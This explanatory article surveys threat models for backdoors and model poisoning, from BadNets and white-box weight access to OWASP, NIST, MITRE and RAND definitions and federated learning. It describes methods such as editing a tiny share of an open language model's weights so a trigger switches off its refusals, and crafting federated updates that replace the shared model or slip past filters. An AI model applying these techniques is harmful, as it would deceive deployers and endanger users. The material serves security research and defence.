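# Model poisoning and attacker control of model weights: threat models in backdoor research

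## Backdoors and the parts of a threat model

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a feature chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. The trigger may be a sticker on a road sign, a few pixels in the corner of a scan, or a phrase in a message to a chatbot. Researchers have studied backdoor attacks on neural networks since 2017, but they make quite different assumptions about what the attacker can do. In some papers the attacker can only add false examples to the training data, while in others the attacker can set the model's weights to any values. These assumptions make up a paper's threat model, and a result about an attack or a defence holds only under the threat model used.

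A bank might use a model to read handwritten amounts on cheques. The model works well unless somebody puts a small dot in the bottom right corner of the box. The dot makes the model read a 1 as a 9, so the bank pays out 900 on a cheque for 100.

### Weights, training and shared models

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The cheque reader multiplies the brightness of each pixel by some of these weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. It repeats these steps over several layers to produce ten scores, one for each digit, and the digit with the highest score is its answer. The file contains only the weights, with no hand-written rule for recognising a 1.

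Training sets them. The developer starts from random values, runs labelled examples through the network, measures the gap between its answers and the labels with a loss function $\mathcal{L}$, and lets an algorithm nudge the weights so that the gap shrinks. If $F_\Theta$ is the network with weights $\Theta$, and each example $x_i$ has the label $z_i$, training searches for

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\right).$$

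In practice it finds good weights, not the best ones. The developer then checks accuracy on a validation set, examples held back from training.

Training a large model from random values is expensive, so developers usually split the work. Pretraining produces a general model from a very large dataset, and fine-tuning continues the training, often briefly, on a smaller dataset for a particular job. Our bank might download a general handwriting model and fine-tune it on its own cheques. Such downloads are routine. Hugging Face, a public repository, hosted nearly 500,000 models at the time of *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024), a paper on what can go wrong when the supplier is hostile. Chatbot developers commonly add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and a second model, the reward model, is trained to predict their preferences.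 Further training then adjusts the chatbot's weights to favour outputs that the reward model scores highly.

### Two requirements and two measures

The attacker wants the model both to perform well on ordinary inputs and to show the attacker's chosen behaviour on triggered ones, according to *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025). If the reader performed poorly on ordinary inputs, the bank would stop using it before anyone drew a dot to trigger the backdoor.

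Each requirement has its own measure. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Suppose a digit classifier correctly labels 9,950 of 10,000 ordinary digits, and labels 990 of 1,000 images of a 1 with the trigger dot as 9s. Its clean accuracy is 99.5% and the attack success rate is 99%.

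Neither number means much alone. A broken digit reader that answers 9 to everything has a perfect attack success rate on dotted 1s, but a clean accuracy of about 10%. Defences also need both numbers, since a defence can stop a backdoor by ruining the model's accuracy. It is a little alarming that Abad and colleagues found that only about 48% of the defence papers from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences reported clean accuracy.

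Models that nobody has tampered with also make mistakes an attacker can exploit. For example, an attacker can often find a tiny change to an image that causes such a model to misclassify it (an adversarial example). *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that opened backdoor research, treated these mistakes as bugs in untampered models. With a backdoor, the attacker adds the flaw and so can choose what triggers it.

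The person who triggers a backdoor need not be the attacker. *ConfGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors in language models, distinguishes triggers that the attacker supplies from common words that users type without knowing their effect, which could be, for instance, to make the model feed them propaganda. Similarly, a cheque reader could be backdoored to misread cheques written in blue ink, so that the forger would never have to touch a cheque.

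### From raw data to a running system

The bank's reader passes through several hands before it reads a real cheque, and an attacker can act at each stage.

If the bank gathers scans from outside sources, an attacker can contribute images of dotted 1s with the label 9, and the training algorithm will pick up the association. This is data poisoning. Labels are a separate point of entry, because the people who label the scans are often not the people who collect them. OWASP's *Machine Learning Security Top 10* (2023), a draft list of risks from a non-profit software security organisation, includes an attacker who bribes the labellers of a spam filter's training data. A bribed labeller who cannot add images must use a trigger that already occurs in the scans. Researchers call it clean-label poisoning when an outsider can submit images but not label them. In RLHF the labels are people's preferences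 between outputs, which an attacker can also falsify.

An attacker can also target the training code. OWASP describes an attacker who uploads a doctored copy of a standard library such as NumPy and waits for the victim to install it. Clean training data does not protect against this. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, cites an attack that lowers a model's performance on chosen classes by manipulating only the random numbers used during training.

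A trained model is a file, and anyone who can write to it can change what the model does. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), a defence paper on language models, considers attackers who upload models after fine-tuning them on poisoned data, manipulating the reward in RLHF, or editing the parameters directly so that the trigger maps to a malicious output.

An attacker can also leave the original file alone and swap the copy that the victim downloads. Gu and colleagues examined this risk in the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained models, which listed 39 of them. Anyone could edit its wiki to link to a different file. An attacker could also break into the server that held the weights, or replace them in transit if the connection was unencrypted. Many entries gave a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, which would expose a swap if the user checked it and the attacker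 had not edited the hash too. For one popular model, with 49 stars and 24 comments, the published hash did not match the file, and none of the comments mentioned it. The likely cause was an innocent update, but a malicious one would apparently have gone unnoticed too. Another 22 entries had no hash.

The last stage is the running system, where somebody draws the dot. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) mentions two other attacks that belong to this stage, prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a language model will process) and the poisoning of documents that a system retrieves. These change the model's input but not its weights, so they are not backdoors in the sense used here.

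Training usually carries the effects of poisoned data, false labels and doctored training code into the model's weights. Attackers differ in how much control they have over this process. An attacker who can only contribute scans depends on the bank's training run to turn them into a working backdoor, and the bank chooses the algorithm, the rest of the data and when to stop. An attacker with write access to the finished weights can change them directly, without depending on the training run or the bank's choices.

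### What a threat model has to specify

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and then the defender's. Most backdoor papers use similar headings. It helps to state the timing separately.

The attacker's goal may be to violate integrity (the cheque reader misreads some 1s as 9s), availability (it becomes too slow or inaccurate to use) or privacy (someone recovers customers' cheques from the model). In 2022, Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack aimed at privacy. Two years later, Feng and Tramèr built one by tampering with a pretrained model's weights.

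The knowledge part of a threat model covers what the attacker knows about the training data, the model and the inputs on which the attack must work. Researchers call an attacker with full knowledge white-box and one who can only send queries black-box, though some also use "white-box" for the power to change a model, which is different from knowing about it.

Vassilev and colleagues list attacker powers that include control over training data, labels, source code, model parameters and test inputs, as well as query access. Backdoors demand a lot of these powers because someone has to plant the behaviour and someone has to present the trigger later.

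The timing of an attack covers both when the attacker acts and what happens to the model afterwards. For example, a backdoor planted before fine-tuning has to survive it.

A threat model also describes the defender. Cinà and colleagues ask whether the defender has the training data, a clean validation set, control over the training procedure, and access to the model's parameters. A bank that trained its own reader has all four, but one that rents a reader as an online service may have only the validation set, which would rule out most of the defences in the literature.

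### BadNets

In 2017, training a large image classifier could take weeks, and many users outsourced it to cloud providers. Earlier poisoning research had mostly assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data. Gu and colleagues argued that this assumption made sense for models that users could train themselves, but that a user who outsources all of the training gives up much more control. They studied two scenarios.

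| | Outsourced training | Downloaded pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pass the user's accuracy test, then err on triggered inputs | The same, after the user has adapted the model to a new task |
| Knowledge | Architecture and training data, but not the user's validation set | The attacker's own model and data |
| Powers | Any change to training, up to setting the weights by hand | The same over the original model, none over the user's retraining |
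| Timing | Before the trainer returns the weights | Before the download |
| Defender's view | Accuracy on held-out examples | Accuracy on public or private validation data |

In the outsourced case the user accepts the weights $\Theta^{adv}$ if accuracy on the validation set reaches some target $a^*$. Write $\mathcal{P}(x)=1$ when the input $x$ contains the trigger, and $\Theta^*$ for the weights that an honest trainer would have returned. The attacker needs

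$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta^{adv}}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$$

and, for every $x$ with $\mathcal{P}(x)=1$,

$$\arg\max F_{\Theta^{adv}}(x) \neq \arg\max F_{\Theta^*}(x).$$

The user's only test concerns the first condition. It carries no information about the second, because the validation set contains no triggers.

The first experiment closely resembled the cheque reader example. The attacker added copies of handwritten digits to the training data, each with a false label and one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. The user chose the architecture, so the attacker could not add a separate dot detector and had to train the same network to read digits and respond to the dot. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for an honestly trained network, and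 the backdoored network failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of triggered images. In a harder variant, where the trigger shifted every digit up by one, the attack still worked on more than 99% of triggered images.

The results for road signs were less consistent. The backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs as speed limits when the signs had a yellow square, a bomb or a flower stuck on them, and average clean accuracy stayed within three points of the honestly trained network's 90.0%. But in the bomb version, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user who checked each class separately might well have noticed.

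The downloaded-model scenario was the hardest for the attacker. A user took the backdoored US sign reader, kept its early layers and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. The backdoor survived only weakly, with 61.6% accuracy on signs with the sticker, against 70.2% for a model retrained from a clean US sign reader. Gu and colleagues then changed the weights by hand, which their threat model allowed but their other experiments had not needed. They had found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present, and they multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by a constant before the user downloaded the model. With a factor of 20, accuracy on stickered signs fell to 45.1%, 25 points below the clean model's, which is the drop reported in the paper's abstract. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%, about four points below the clean model's. A factor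 of 100 reduced the two figures to 30.8% and 59.4%, but few users would accept a model with such low accuracy on clean signs.

BadNets is now mostly a benchmark. Abad and colleagues found it among the attacks that defence papers test against most often, and called that set arguably outdated. Its downloaded-model scenario has lasted better than its sticker triggers. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), the attacker tunes a language model to drop its safety guardrails when a trigger appears, and checks both the attack success rate and performance on ordinary tasks so that people will adopt the model. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), the attacker publishes such a model in a public repository, and the person who downloads it can only send it prompts and read the answers. This restriction is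 odd if taken literally, because that person has the weights, but most users could do little with them without the original model for comparison or knowledge of the trigger.

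## What white-box access to the weights means

In software testing, a white-box tester can read a program's source code, while a black-box tester can only run the program. Backdoor researchers have borrowed both terms but do not agree on what "white-box" covers. Depending on the paper, a white-box attacker may be able to rewrite every weight or unable to change any. Sometimes the term instead describes the person checking the model for tampering.

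Most confusion about white-box access can be cleared up by specifying whether the attacker or the defender has it, whether it allows reading or writing the weights, and whether it comes before or after the victim's own training.

### The attacker's access or the defender's

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company called Snoogle to train a loan classifier. Snoogle plants a backdoor and sells applicants tiny changes to their details that guarantee approval. In the paper, "white-box" refers to the bank's power to detect the backdoor, not Snoogle's power to plant it, though a footnote notes that using the term for the attacker's power is perhaps typical.

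Their definition makes the point precisely. Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier, $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, and $D$ any efficient program that tries to tell them apart, with an output of 1 meaning "backdoored". The backdoor is white-box undetectable if

$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\right|$$

is negligible even when $D$ receives a full description of the classifier, including its architecture, weights and training data. For black-box undetectability, $D$ can only submit inputs and see the answers. Neither condition says anything about Snoogle's powers. In fact Snoogle has less freedom in the white-box part of the paper, where it must run an agreed algorithm on the agreed data and can tamper only with the random numbers. In the black-box part it can alter any finished classifier. Someone who took "white-box" to describe the attacker would get this backwards.

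The strength of a result also depends on who has white-box access. Access to the weights makes the attacker's job easier, so an attack that needs it is a weaker result than one that does not. A backdoor is harder to hide from a defender who has the weights, so an attack that evades such a defender is a stronger result than one that evades only a defender limited to queries. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that an auditor with the weights can run every test available to an auditor who can only send queries, as well as others.

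*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) also uses "white-box" to describe the defender's access. The attacker can poison the data, manipulate the training or edit the weights directly, and the white-box detector receives all the parameters. The defender has to judge the model from those parameters alone, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box bank also has the training data.

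Abad and colleagues apply "white-box" to both the attacker and the defender. Both have full access to the weights, the training process and the training data, although the defender does not know whether the data is poisoned. In their black-box setting, the defender can only query the model, and the attacker can influence it only indirectly, for example by putting stickers on stop signs and hoping that somebody photographs them for a training set. They call all other settings grey-box.

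This scheme works badly for downloaded models. A hostile supplier controls everything about the model it uploads, while the bank that downloads it gets the weights but usually not the training data. Abad and colleagues' example of grey-box access is a defender who has the weights but no training data, yet they also list fine-tuning a model from Hugging Face as a white-box case. If the bank's access is grey-box, it has the same label as that of an attacker who can only add a few samples to someone else's dataset. Describing the attacker's and defender's access separately would be clearer.

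### Reading and writing

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (2025) uses "white-box" to describe what an attacker knows, and lists control over the model's parameters separately. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020, still updated), a catalogue of attack techniques, similarly has one entry for "white-box" access, meaning complete knowledge of the architecture and parameters, and another for manipulating a model. Somebody who steals a copy of the cheque reader has white-box access. The thief can find and test adversarial examples offline without the bank noticing, but this does not change the bank's own reader.

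A "white-box" attacker may not even be able to read the weights. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) describes a white-box attacker who knows the victim's architecture and can draw on similar data. The attacker works out a trigger on a surrogate model, and the formal condition requires only that the surrogate have the same architecture as the victim's model, not the same weights. The attacker acts before the victim trains, so the final weights do not exist yet. In every setting, the attacker can only add poisoned samples to the training data.

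In *BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the attacker obtains "white-box access" to an open-weight language model, modifies a restricted part of it and distributes the result. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read its weights, so the threat comes from modifying the model and distributing it. Fogel and colleagues changed only 0.019% of the parameters of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next so that a trigger would switch off its refusals. The trigger raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 0.9% to 47.8% on one benchmark and from 0.0% to 64.0% on another.

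Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, distinguishes more carefully between access to the weights and access to the running model. The attacker has "read–write access" to the weight file but cannot observe the victim's queries, outputs or internal activations once the model is running. Tanveer excludes attacks that need "white-box access to the victim's runtime", so the paper uses "white-box access" for something this attacker lacks, even though the attacker can change any weight in the model. In one experiment, Tanveer changed about 0.0002% of the entries in Phi-2, a language model with 2.78 billion parameters. The edit changed between five and six thousand numbers, took 332 seconds, and made the model produce a chosen marker when the trigger was present.

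Defenders can have write access too. A platform that scans uploads might only read the weights to decide whether to reject the file, but a user who has downloaded the model can also prune or fine-tune it. Abad and colleagues assume that defenders who act after training can both analyse and modify the model, and nearly 60% of the defences in their survey are applied after training.

It also matters which weights the defender can read. Tanveer distinguishes a defender who has a known clean copy of the base model from one who has only the suspect file. Comparing the suspect file with a clean copy of Phi-2 made the edited rows of weights easy to spot (the largest change was 226 standard deviations above the average row's). A defender without a clean copy can't make that comparison, and the defender in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* doesn't have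 one either.

### Before or after the victim's training

If the bank downloads a handwriting model and fine-tunes it on its own cheques, the supplier can read and write the original weights but may never see the fine-tuned ones. An attacker who wants the model to misread dotted 1s does not need to see the fine-tuned weights, as long as the backdoor survives fine-tuning. An attacker who wants to recover the cheques needs some access to the fine-tuned model, and Feng and Tramèr use "white-box" for an attacker who can read its weights.

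Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, avoid the ambiguity by specifying which model the attacker has white-box access to. They study knowledge distillation, in which the victim trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", usually so that it can run on a phone or similar device. Their attacker is white-box "relative to the teacher model", with full control over its architecture, data and training. The attacker then publishes the teacher without knowing the student's architecture or the distillation method, and knows only that the victim's data resembles the attacker's own.

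In the standard version of distillation, the student's weights minimise the average of

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(z_S(x),y)+\alpha\tau^2\,\mathcal{L}_{KL}\left(p_T^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,p_S^{\tau}(x)\right).$$

The first term measures how far the student's scores $z_S$ are from the correct label $y$. The second measures how far the student's probabilities $p_S$ are from the teacher's, $p_T$. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms, and $\tau$ smooths the probabilities. The student receives none of the attacker's weights. They affect the loss only through $p_T$, the teacher's outputs on the victim's images, which contain no triggers.

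The backdoor still transfers to the student. Wang and Zhao plant it by fine-tuning a clean teacher with a very small learning rate. They suggest that this ties the backdoor to the ordinary task, so that the teacher's outputs on clean images contain a faint trace of it for the student to learn. The attacker has complete write access to the teacher's weights but none to those of the student, which is the model that causes the harm.

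### Six actors

The table applies the three questions to people who might have access to a model. The victim is whoever ends up relying on the model, such as the bank.

| Actor | Usual side | Reading weights | Writing weights | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Attacker, if hostile | Everything it releases | Everything it releases | Before the victim's training; afterwards only if it also hosts the result |
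| Insider at the victim | Attacker | Depends on permissions | Depends on permissions | Before, during or after |
| Thief of a publishing account | Attacker | The published file, and any private ones in the account | Can replace the file for future downloads | Before the victim's training, if there is any |
| Ordinary downloader of an open model | Defender | The whole published file | Own copy only | Before and after their own training |
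| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Either | Usually none, only queries | None directly; supplies training examples | Examples before, queries after |
| Annotator | Attacker, if bribed | None | None; can change labels | Before or during training |

The insider's row is the least informative, because an employee may have permission to start a training run but not to replace the deployed model, or vice versa. The customer of a fine-tuning service can be the victim or the attacker. If the service is hostile, the customer has little to inspect. A hostile customer can use training examples to plant a backdoor in the tuned model, but this harms other people only if they use that model.

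The annotator has the least access. MITRE lists altered labels and manipulated feedback under training data poisoning, separately from its entry on manipulating models. That seems right, since a false label changes the weights only through a training run that the annotator does not control.

### Hard cases

Write access in a threat model has to mean the power to change the weights that the victim will use. Suppose somebody downloads the handwriting model and backdoors the copy on their laptop. They can change every weight in that copy, but the bank uses a different file. One test is whether the victim's model would change if the attacker altered a single weight. Here it would not, so this person has only read access to the bank's model.

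The downloader could publish the altered copy, since anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face without restriction, as Choudhary and colleagues note. The downloader would then be a model provider, but the bank would still have to choose that model. Fogel and colleagues assume that the victim accepts the modified file and do not study how an attacker would get it past an integrity check. This is a reasonable way to limit a paper's scope, but without that assumption, their attacker is only a downloader with an altered copy of the model.

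Now suppose an attacker can upload files to the bank's model store but cannot open the ones already there. The bank will run whatever the attacker uploads, so the attacker has full write access but no read access. The small edits made by Fogel and colleagues and by Tanveer start from the original weights and leave nearly all of them unchanged. Without the original weights, this attacker has to upload a complete substitute that fits the bank's software and reads cheques about as well as the original, or the bank will notice the change. Read access would help the attacker stay hidden, but the attacker can control the model without it. If the bank's model is public, the attacker can avoid this problem by downloading the original.

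Some models come in parts. Fogel and colleagues also attacked a small model built on Engram, a design that keeps some of a language model's parameters in large lookup tables. A supplier can distribute the tables separately, so an attacker could replace them and leave the main file untouched. An attacker who could not read the main file would have to make tables that work with weights they had never seen. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the corresponding parameters are inside the main checkpoint files, so an attacker would have to modify those files to change them.

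The last case is the attacker who writes before the bank fine-tunes. This attacker can set the starting weights $\Theta_0$ to anything, but the bank's training then moves them. With learning rate $\eta$ and $n$ steps of simple gradient descent, the deployed weights are

$$\Theta_n = \Theta_0 - \eta\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{bank}(\Theta_t).$$

The bank chooses $\eta$, $n$ and the data behind $\mathcal{L}_{bank}$. The attacker chooses $\Theta_0$, which affects both the first term and the sum, because each gradient depends on the weights reached so far. If the bank freezes some layers, as the user in BadNets did with the early ones, those layers keep the attacker's values. A threat model should therefore specify that this attacker has write access to the initial weights.

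Even an attacker who edits the weights after all training is over may not be the last to change them. Users often round a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. Tanveer simulated rounding to 8 bits on three language models that had each produced the attacker's exact output when triggered, and none of them produced it afterward. An attacker who expected the rounding might be able to plan for it, but Tanveer did not test this.

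## How OWASP and other bodies define model poisoning

OWASP (2023) defines model poisoning as using write access to make a model misbehave. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a volunteer community backed by a non-profit foundation that publishes free tools and guidance on securing software. Model poisoning is the last of the ten risks on its machine learning list, under the code ML10:2023. Other bodies use the term more broadly, as does OWASP in its later publications.

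The machine learning list is a draft (version 0.3) and carries a warning that it changes often. Its repository has the "Incubator" label, which OWASP gives to early-stage work. The glossary has no entries, and the references section of ML10 is empty. A researcher can reasonably cite ML10 for the meaning of a term, but it contains no evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack.

### ML10:2023

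OWASP defines model poisoning (ML10) as an attack in which the attacker "manipulates the model's parameters to cause it to behave in an undesirable way". Its definition of data poisoning (ML02) is almost identical, with "the training data" in place of the parameters. OWASP doesn't mention a trigger in either definition, so ML10 covers an attacker who only ruins the model as well as one who plants a backdoor.

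OWASP's example also involves a bank that reads cheques by machine. The attacker changes the parameters so that the model reads a 5 as a 2, and then slips forged cheques into the clearing process. The details are a little careless, because a forged cheque for 500 would pay out only 200. The change also has no trigger, so the model would misread everybody's 5s. If a tenth of all digits are 5s, the bank's next accuracy test would show a drop of about ten points.

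A more serious problem is that OWASP's definition is unclear about how the attacker changes the parameters. Its example allows for "altering the images in the training dataset or directly modifying the parameters", but altering the images is data poisoning, which is ML02. All training changes parameters, so a definition based on changed parameters also covers data poisoning unless it specifies who makes the change. If "manipulates" means writing to the weights directly, altering the images belongs under ML02, but if it means any influence over the weights, ML02 is a special case of ML10.

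OWASP names two groups of attackers: outsiders with the knowledge and resources to manipulate deep learning models, and malicious insiders at the developer. Both exploit poor access controls on the model's code and parameters, insecure coding, and too little monitoring and logging.

OWASP's risk scores are harder to interpret. Model poisoning gets 5 for exploitability ("easy"), compared with 3 for data poisoning. It gets 3 for detectability, compared with 2, where a higher number means that the victim can detect the attack more easily. It also gets a "technical" score of 3, compared with 4, which OWASP lists under impact but explains in other entries as the skill that the attack requires. Taken together, the scores imply that editing parameters is easier than poisoning data, which is plausible for somebody who already has write access, since Tanveer's edit of Phi-2 took less than six minutes.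 However, OWASP does not explain how it arrived at the scores and warns that they are only a sample based on the cheque example, so they are weak evidence about how easily an attacker could get write access.

### Would the recommended prevention work?

OWASP recommends regularisation, robust model design and cryptographic techniques. Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the loss that training minimises. The common L2 version is

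$$\mathcal{L}_{reg}(\Theta)=\mathcal{L}(\Theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (L1 uses the sum of the weights' absolute values.) The penalty discourages the network from devoting large weights to a few unusual examples, so it might weaken a backdoor that depends on a handful of poisoned scans. But it acts only during training. An attacker who changes the finished weights from $\Theta^*$ to $\Theta^*+\Delta$ can choose any $\Delta$, and $\lambda$ has no effect on it.

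If the bank trains the model further, the penalty does shrink the edit, but usually only slightly. Suppose the attacker has enlarged a weight that has no effect on how the model processes the bank's own cheques, so the ordinary loss doesn't change it. With learning rate $\eta$, each step of gradient descent multiplies this weight by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\eta$ is 0.00001 and $\lambda$ is 0.01, the weight still has 99.9% of the attacker's value after 10,000 steps. Some fine-tuning methods instead penalise distance from the starting weights, which would tend to preserve the attacker's edit.

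Robust design, which OWASP takes to mean robust architectures and activation functions, has the same weakness, because an attacker who can write to the model file can often replace the whole model with one of a different design.

The remaining recommendation, cryptography, is the only one aimed at the weights themselves. OWASP lists poor access control first among the weaknesses behind model poisoning but does not recommend improving it, although it does for data poisoning. Access control limits who can write to the file, so it can keep out an intruder but cannot stop an employee whose job includes updating the model.

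An integrity check detects changes to the model file but does not prevent them. The bank computes a hash of the file after training, stores it where people with access to the model cannot edit it, and compares it with a fresh hash before loading the model. OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats*, part of a separate OWASP guide that contributors edit on GitHub, recommends this comparison before deployment and at every update. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so making a very small edit does not help an attacker avoid detection. Encryption alone would keep the weights secret but would not reveal that somebody had altered them.

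The bank can also sign the file, so that an attacker who replaces both the file and its hash still needs the bank's private key. But according to PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of MITRE's advice, a signature guarantees only that nobody has manipulated the model since it was signed. A hostile supplier can still validly sign its own backdoored model.

### OWASP's later texts

OWASP also publishes a list of risks for applications that use large language models. One entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025), covers both kinds of poisoning but is mostly about data. It defines data poisoning as the manipulation of pretraining, fine-tuning or embedding data (the last being text that a system converts into lists of numbers), but does not define model poisoning. One paragraph discusses backdoors in shared models and malware in model files. Its example of malware is "malicious pickling",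 which exploits Python's pickle format. The format can store instructions as well as data, so loading a pickled model can run an attacker's code.

Most of the ten recommended measures also concern data, such as tracking its origins, vetting its vendors and recording its versions. None involves checking the hash or signature of a model file. One measure lists federated learning among "adversarial techniques" for testing robustness. This is odd because federated learning is a way to train a model jointly, and it gives attackers more opportunities to poison the model.

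OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August 2026. Data and model poisoning fell one place to LLM05:2026, in the first ranking to take account of recorded incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's guide to the changes, says the new entry "absorbs fine-tuning subversion". The supply chain entry, LLM04:2026, now includes "artifact-trust failure". The first phrase presumably refers to attackers misusing fine-tuning to change a model's behaviour, and the second to users loading a model file without good reason to trust it. If so, a backdoored model could belong in either entry, depending on whether it is classified by how the attacker made it or by how the user came to run it.

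OWASP AI Exchange cites LLM05:2026 under data poisoning and refers readers to the supply chain entry for manipulated third-party models. Its own terminology is more careful. In the broad sense, development-time "model poisoning" covers any manipulation of the engineering environment or supply chain that alters the model's behaviour. This includes data poisoning, which also covers data that a finished model receives as context. Development-environment model poisoning means that the attacker tampers with the parameters, code, configuration or libraries in the developer's own environment. Supply-chain model poisoning means that the victim obtains a model that somebody has already manipulated by editing its weights or poisoning its training data.

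It is practical to treat supplied models separately because the attack has already happened by the time the bank downloads a poisoned model, so it is too late to protect the parameters. The bank also can no longer filter the original training data or add enough clean examples to outnumber the poisoned ones during the original training. It can still fine-tune or prune the model, compare it with others, and choose its suppliers carefully. The categories overlap in one case, when somebody alters data at a supplier that then trains and delivers a model. The AI Exchange lists this case under data poisoning, but it is also supply-chain model poisoning.

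### NIST, MITRE and RAND

In the part of its taxonomy that covers predictive models, such as classifiers, NIST describes model poisoning as an attempt to "directly modify the trained ML model" and give it malicious functions. In its first example, an attack called TrojNN, the attacker modifies the model somewhat indirectly, by deriving a trigger from a trained network, adding it to outside data and retraining the network on that data. NIST apparently counts this as model poisoning because the attacker controls the model being retrained.

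NIST lists six attacker capabilities for predictive models, of which "model control" is the closest to write access. Another, the "label limit", is a restriction on the attacker and applies in clean-label poisoning. NIST's list for generative models is shorter and adds control over resources, such as web pages, that a model reads while running.

NIST's definition of model control for generative AI is broader than write access. It includes attackers who use a public fine-tuning service or download openly available weights. Both can remove a model's refusals for their own use without changing the model that the bank runs. NIST treats this as a separate attack that uses the same capability.

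MITRE's ATLAS catalogue classifies model manipulation by the part of the model that the attacker changes. Its entry "Manipulate AI Model" has separate headings for weights, architecture, embedded malware and, since July 2026, the logic that builds prompts. Some file formats package a prompt template with the weights, so an attacker can insert hidden instructions without altering the weights. Checking only a hash of the weights would miss this change. OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends verifying everything a model needs to run, including its configuration, vocabulary and inference code.

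MITRE's entry for weights, "Poison AI Model", covers direct edits, training on poisoned data, further fine-tuning and other interference with training. This is much wider than a literal reading of OWASP's ML10, and it overlaps with MITRE's separate entry for training data poisoning. One way to distinguish the two entries is by who runs the training. It is model poisoning if the attacker trains the model on poisoned data, and data poisoning if the attacker only slips examples into a dataset that a bank uses for training. MITRE does not make this distinction explicitly.

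The research organisation RAND prefers the term "model manipulation". In RAND's *Model Manipulation*, the attacker "alters, replaces, or steals a pretrained model" and embeds malicious functions in its weights, architecture, configuration or execution environment. Theft fits this definition badly because it leaves the victim's model unchanged, and OWASP lists it separately. RAND's list of attack routes is more useful. It includes compromised suppliers, insiders, stolen credentials and tampering while somebody builds or packages the model. RAND rates the consequences as high and the difficulty as moderate, a less alarming rating than OWASP's "easy". But RAND adds that public model repositories and poor records of where models come from have made such attacks easier.

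### Federated learning

In federated learning, several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Fifty banks could build a cheque reader this way. A central server sends them the current weights, each bank trains on its own cheques and returns an update, and the server combines the updates into a new model. With simple averaging, the new weights are

$$\Theta_{t+1}=\Theta_t+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i,$$

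where $u_i$ is the update from bank $i$ and $n$ is the number of banks. Much of the research on model poisoning concerns a participant that sends a corrupted update. In fact, NIST reports that researchers have designed most model poisoning attacks for federated learning, so a paper may use the term in this sense without explaining it.

A dishonest bank can of course poison its own cheques and then train as instructed. But it can also skip the training and write the update by hand. Suppose it wants the shared model to have the weights $\Theta^{adv}$. Late in training, when the other banks' updates are close to zero, it can send

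$$u_1=n\left(\Theta^{adv}-\Theta_t\right).$$

The server divides this by $n$ and adds it to $\Theta_t$, which gives almost exactly $\Theta^{adv}$. One of the fifty banks has replaced the whole model, so it effectively has full write access for that round.

However, the attacking bank's update is fifty times as large as the change it wants, which makes the update easy to spot. If the server clips any update longer than some limit $c$ down to that length, one bank can move the model by at most $c/n$ in a round. Servers can also discard updates that differ too much from the rest. According to NIST, determined attackers can get around such filters by designing updates that stay within the limits, while clipping and added noise help somewhat but usually reduce accuracy.

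NIST notes that most of these backdoors fade from the shared model unless the compromised participants return regularly, although a backdoor lasts longer in parameters that the model seldom uses. Making the model generally inaccurate usually takes a large share of the participants. A federated attacker controls an update at each round, but the server's rules determine how much of it reaches the shared weights.

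### Five cases under six schemes

Consider five attacks on the bank:

- An intruder edits the weights of the finished cheque reader in the bank's own model store.
- A supplier trains a reader on dotted 1s with the label 9 and publishes it, and the bank downloads it.
- A downloaded model has sound weights, but its file contains malware that runs on loading.
- A bribed annotator gives false preference labels during the bank's RLHF training of a chatbot.
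- One participant sends a corrupted update to a federated cheque reader.

Some of the placements in the table are judgement calls, because most of the bodies do not discuss every case.

| Scheme | Edited checkpoint | Shared checkpoint trained on poisoned data | Malware in model file | False preference label | Corrupted federated update |
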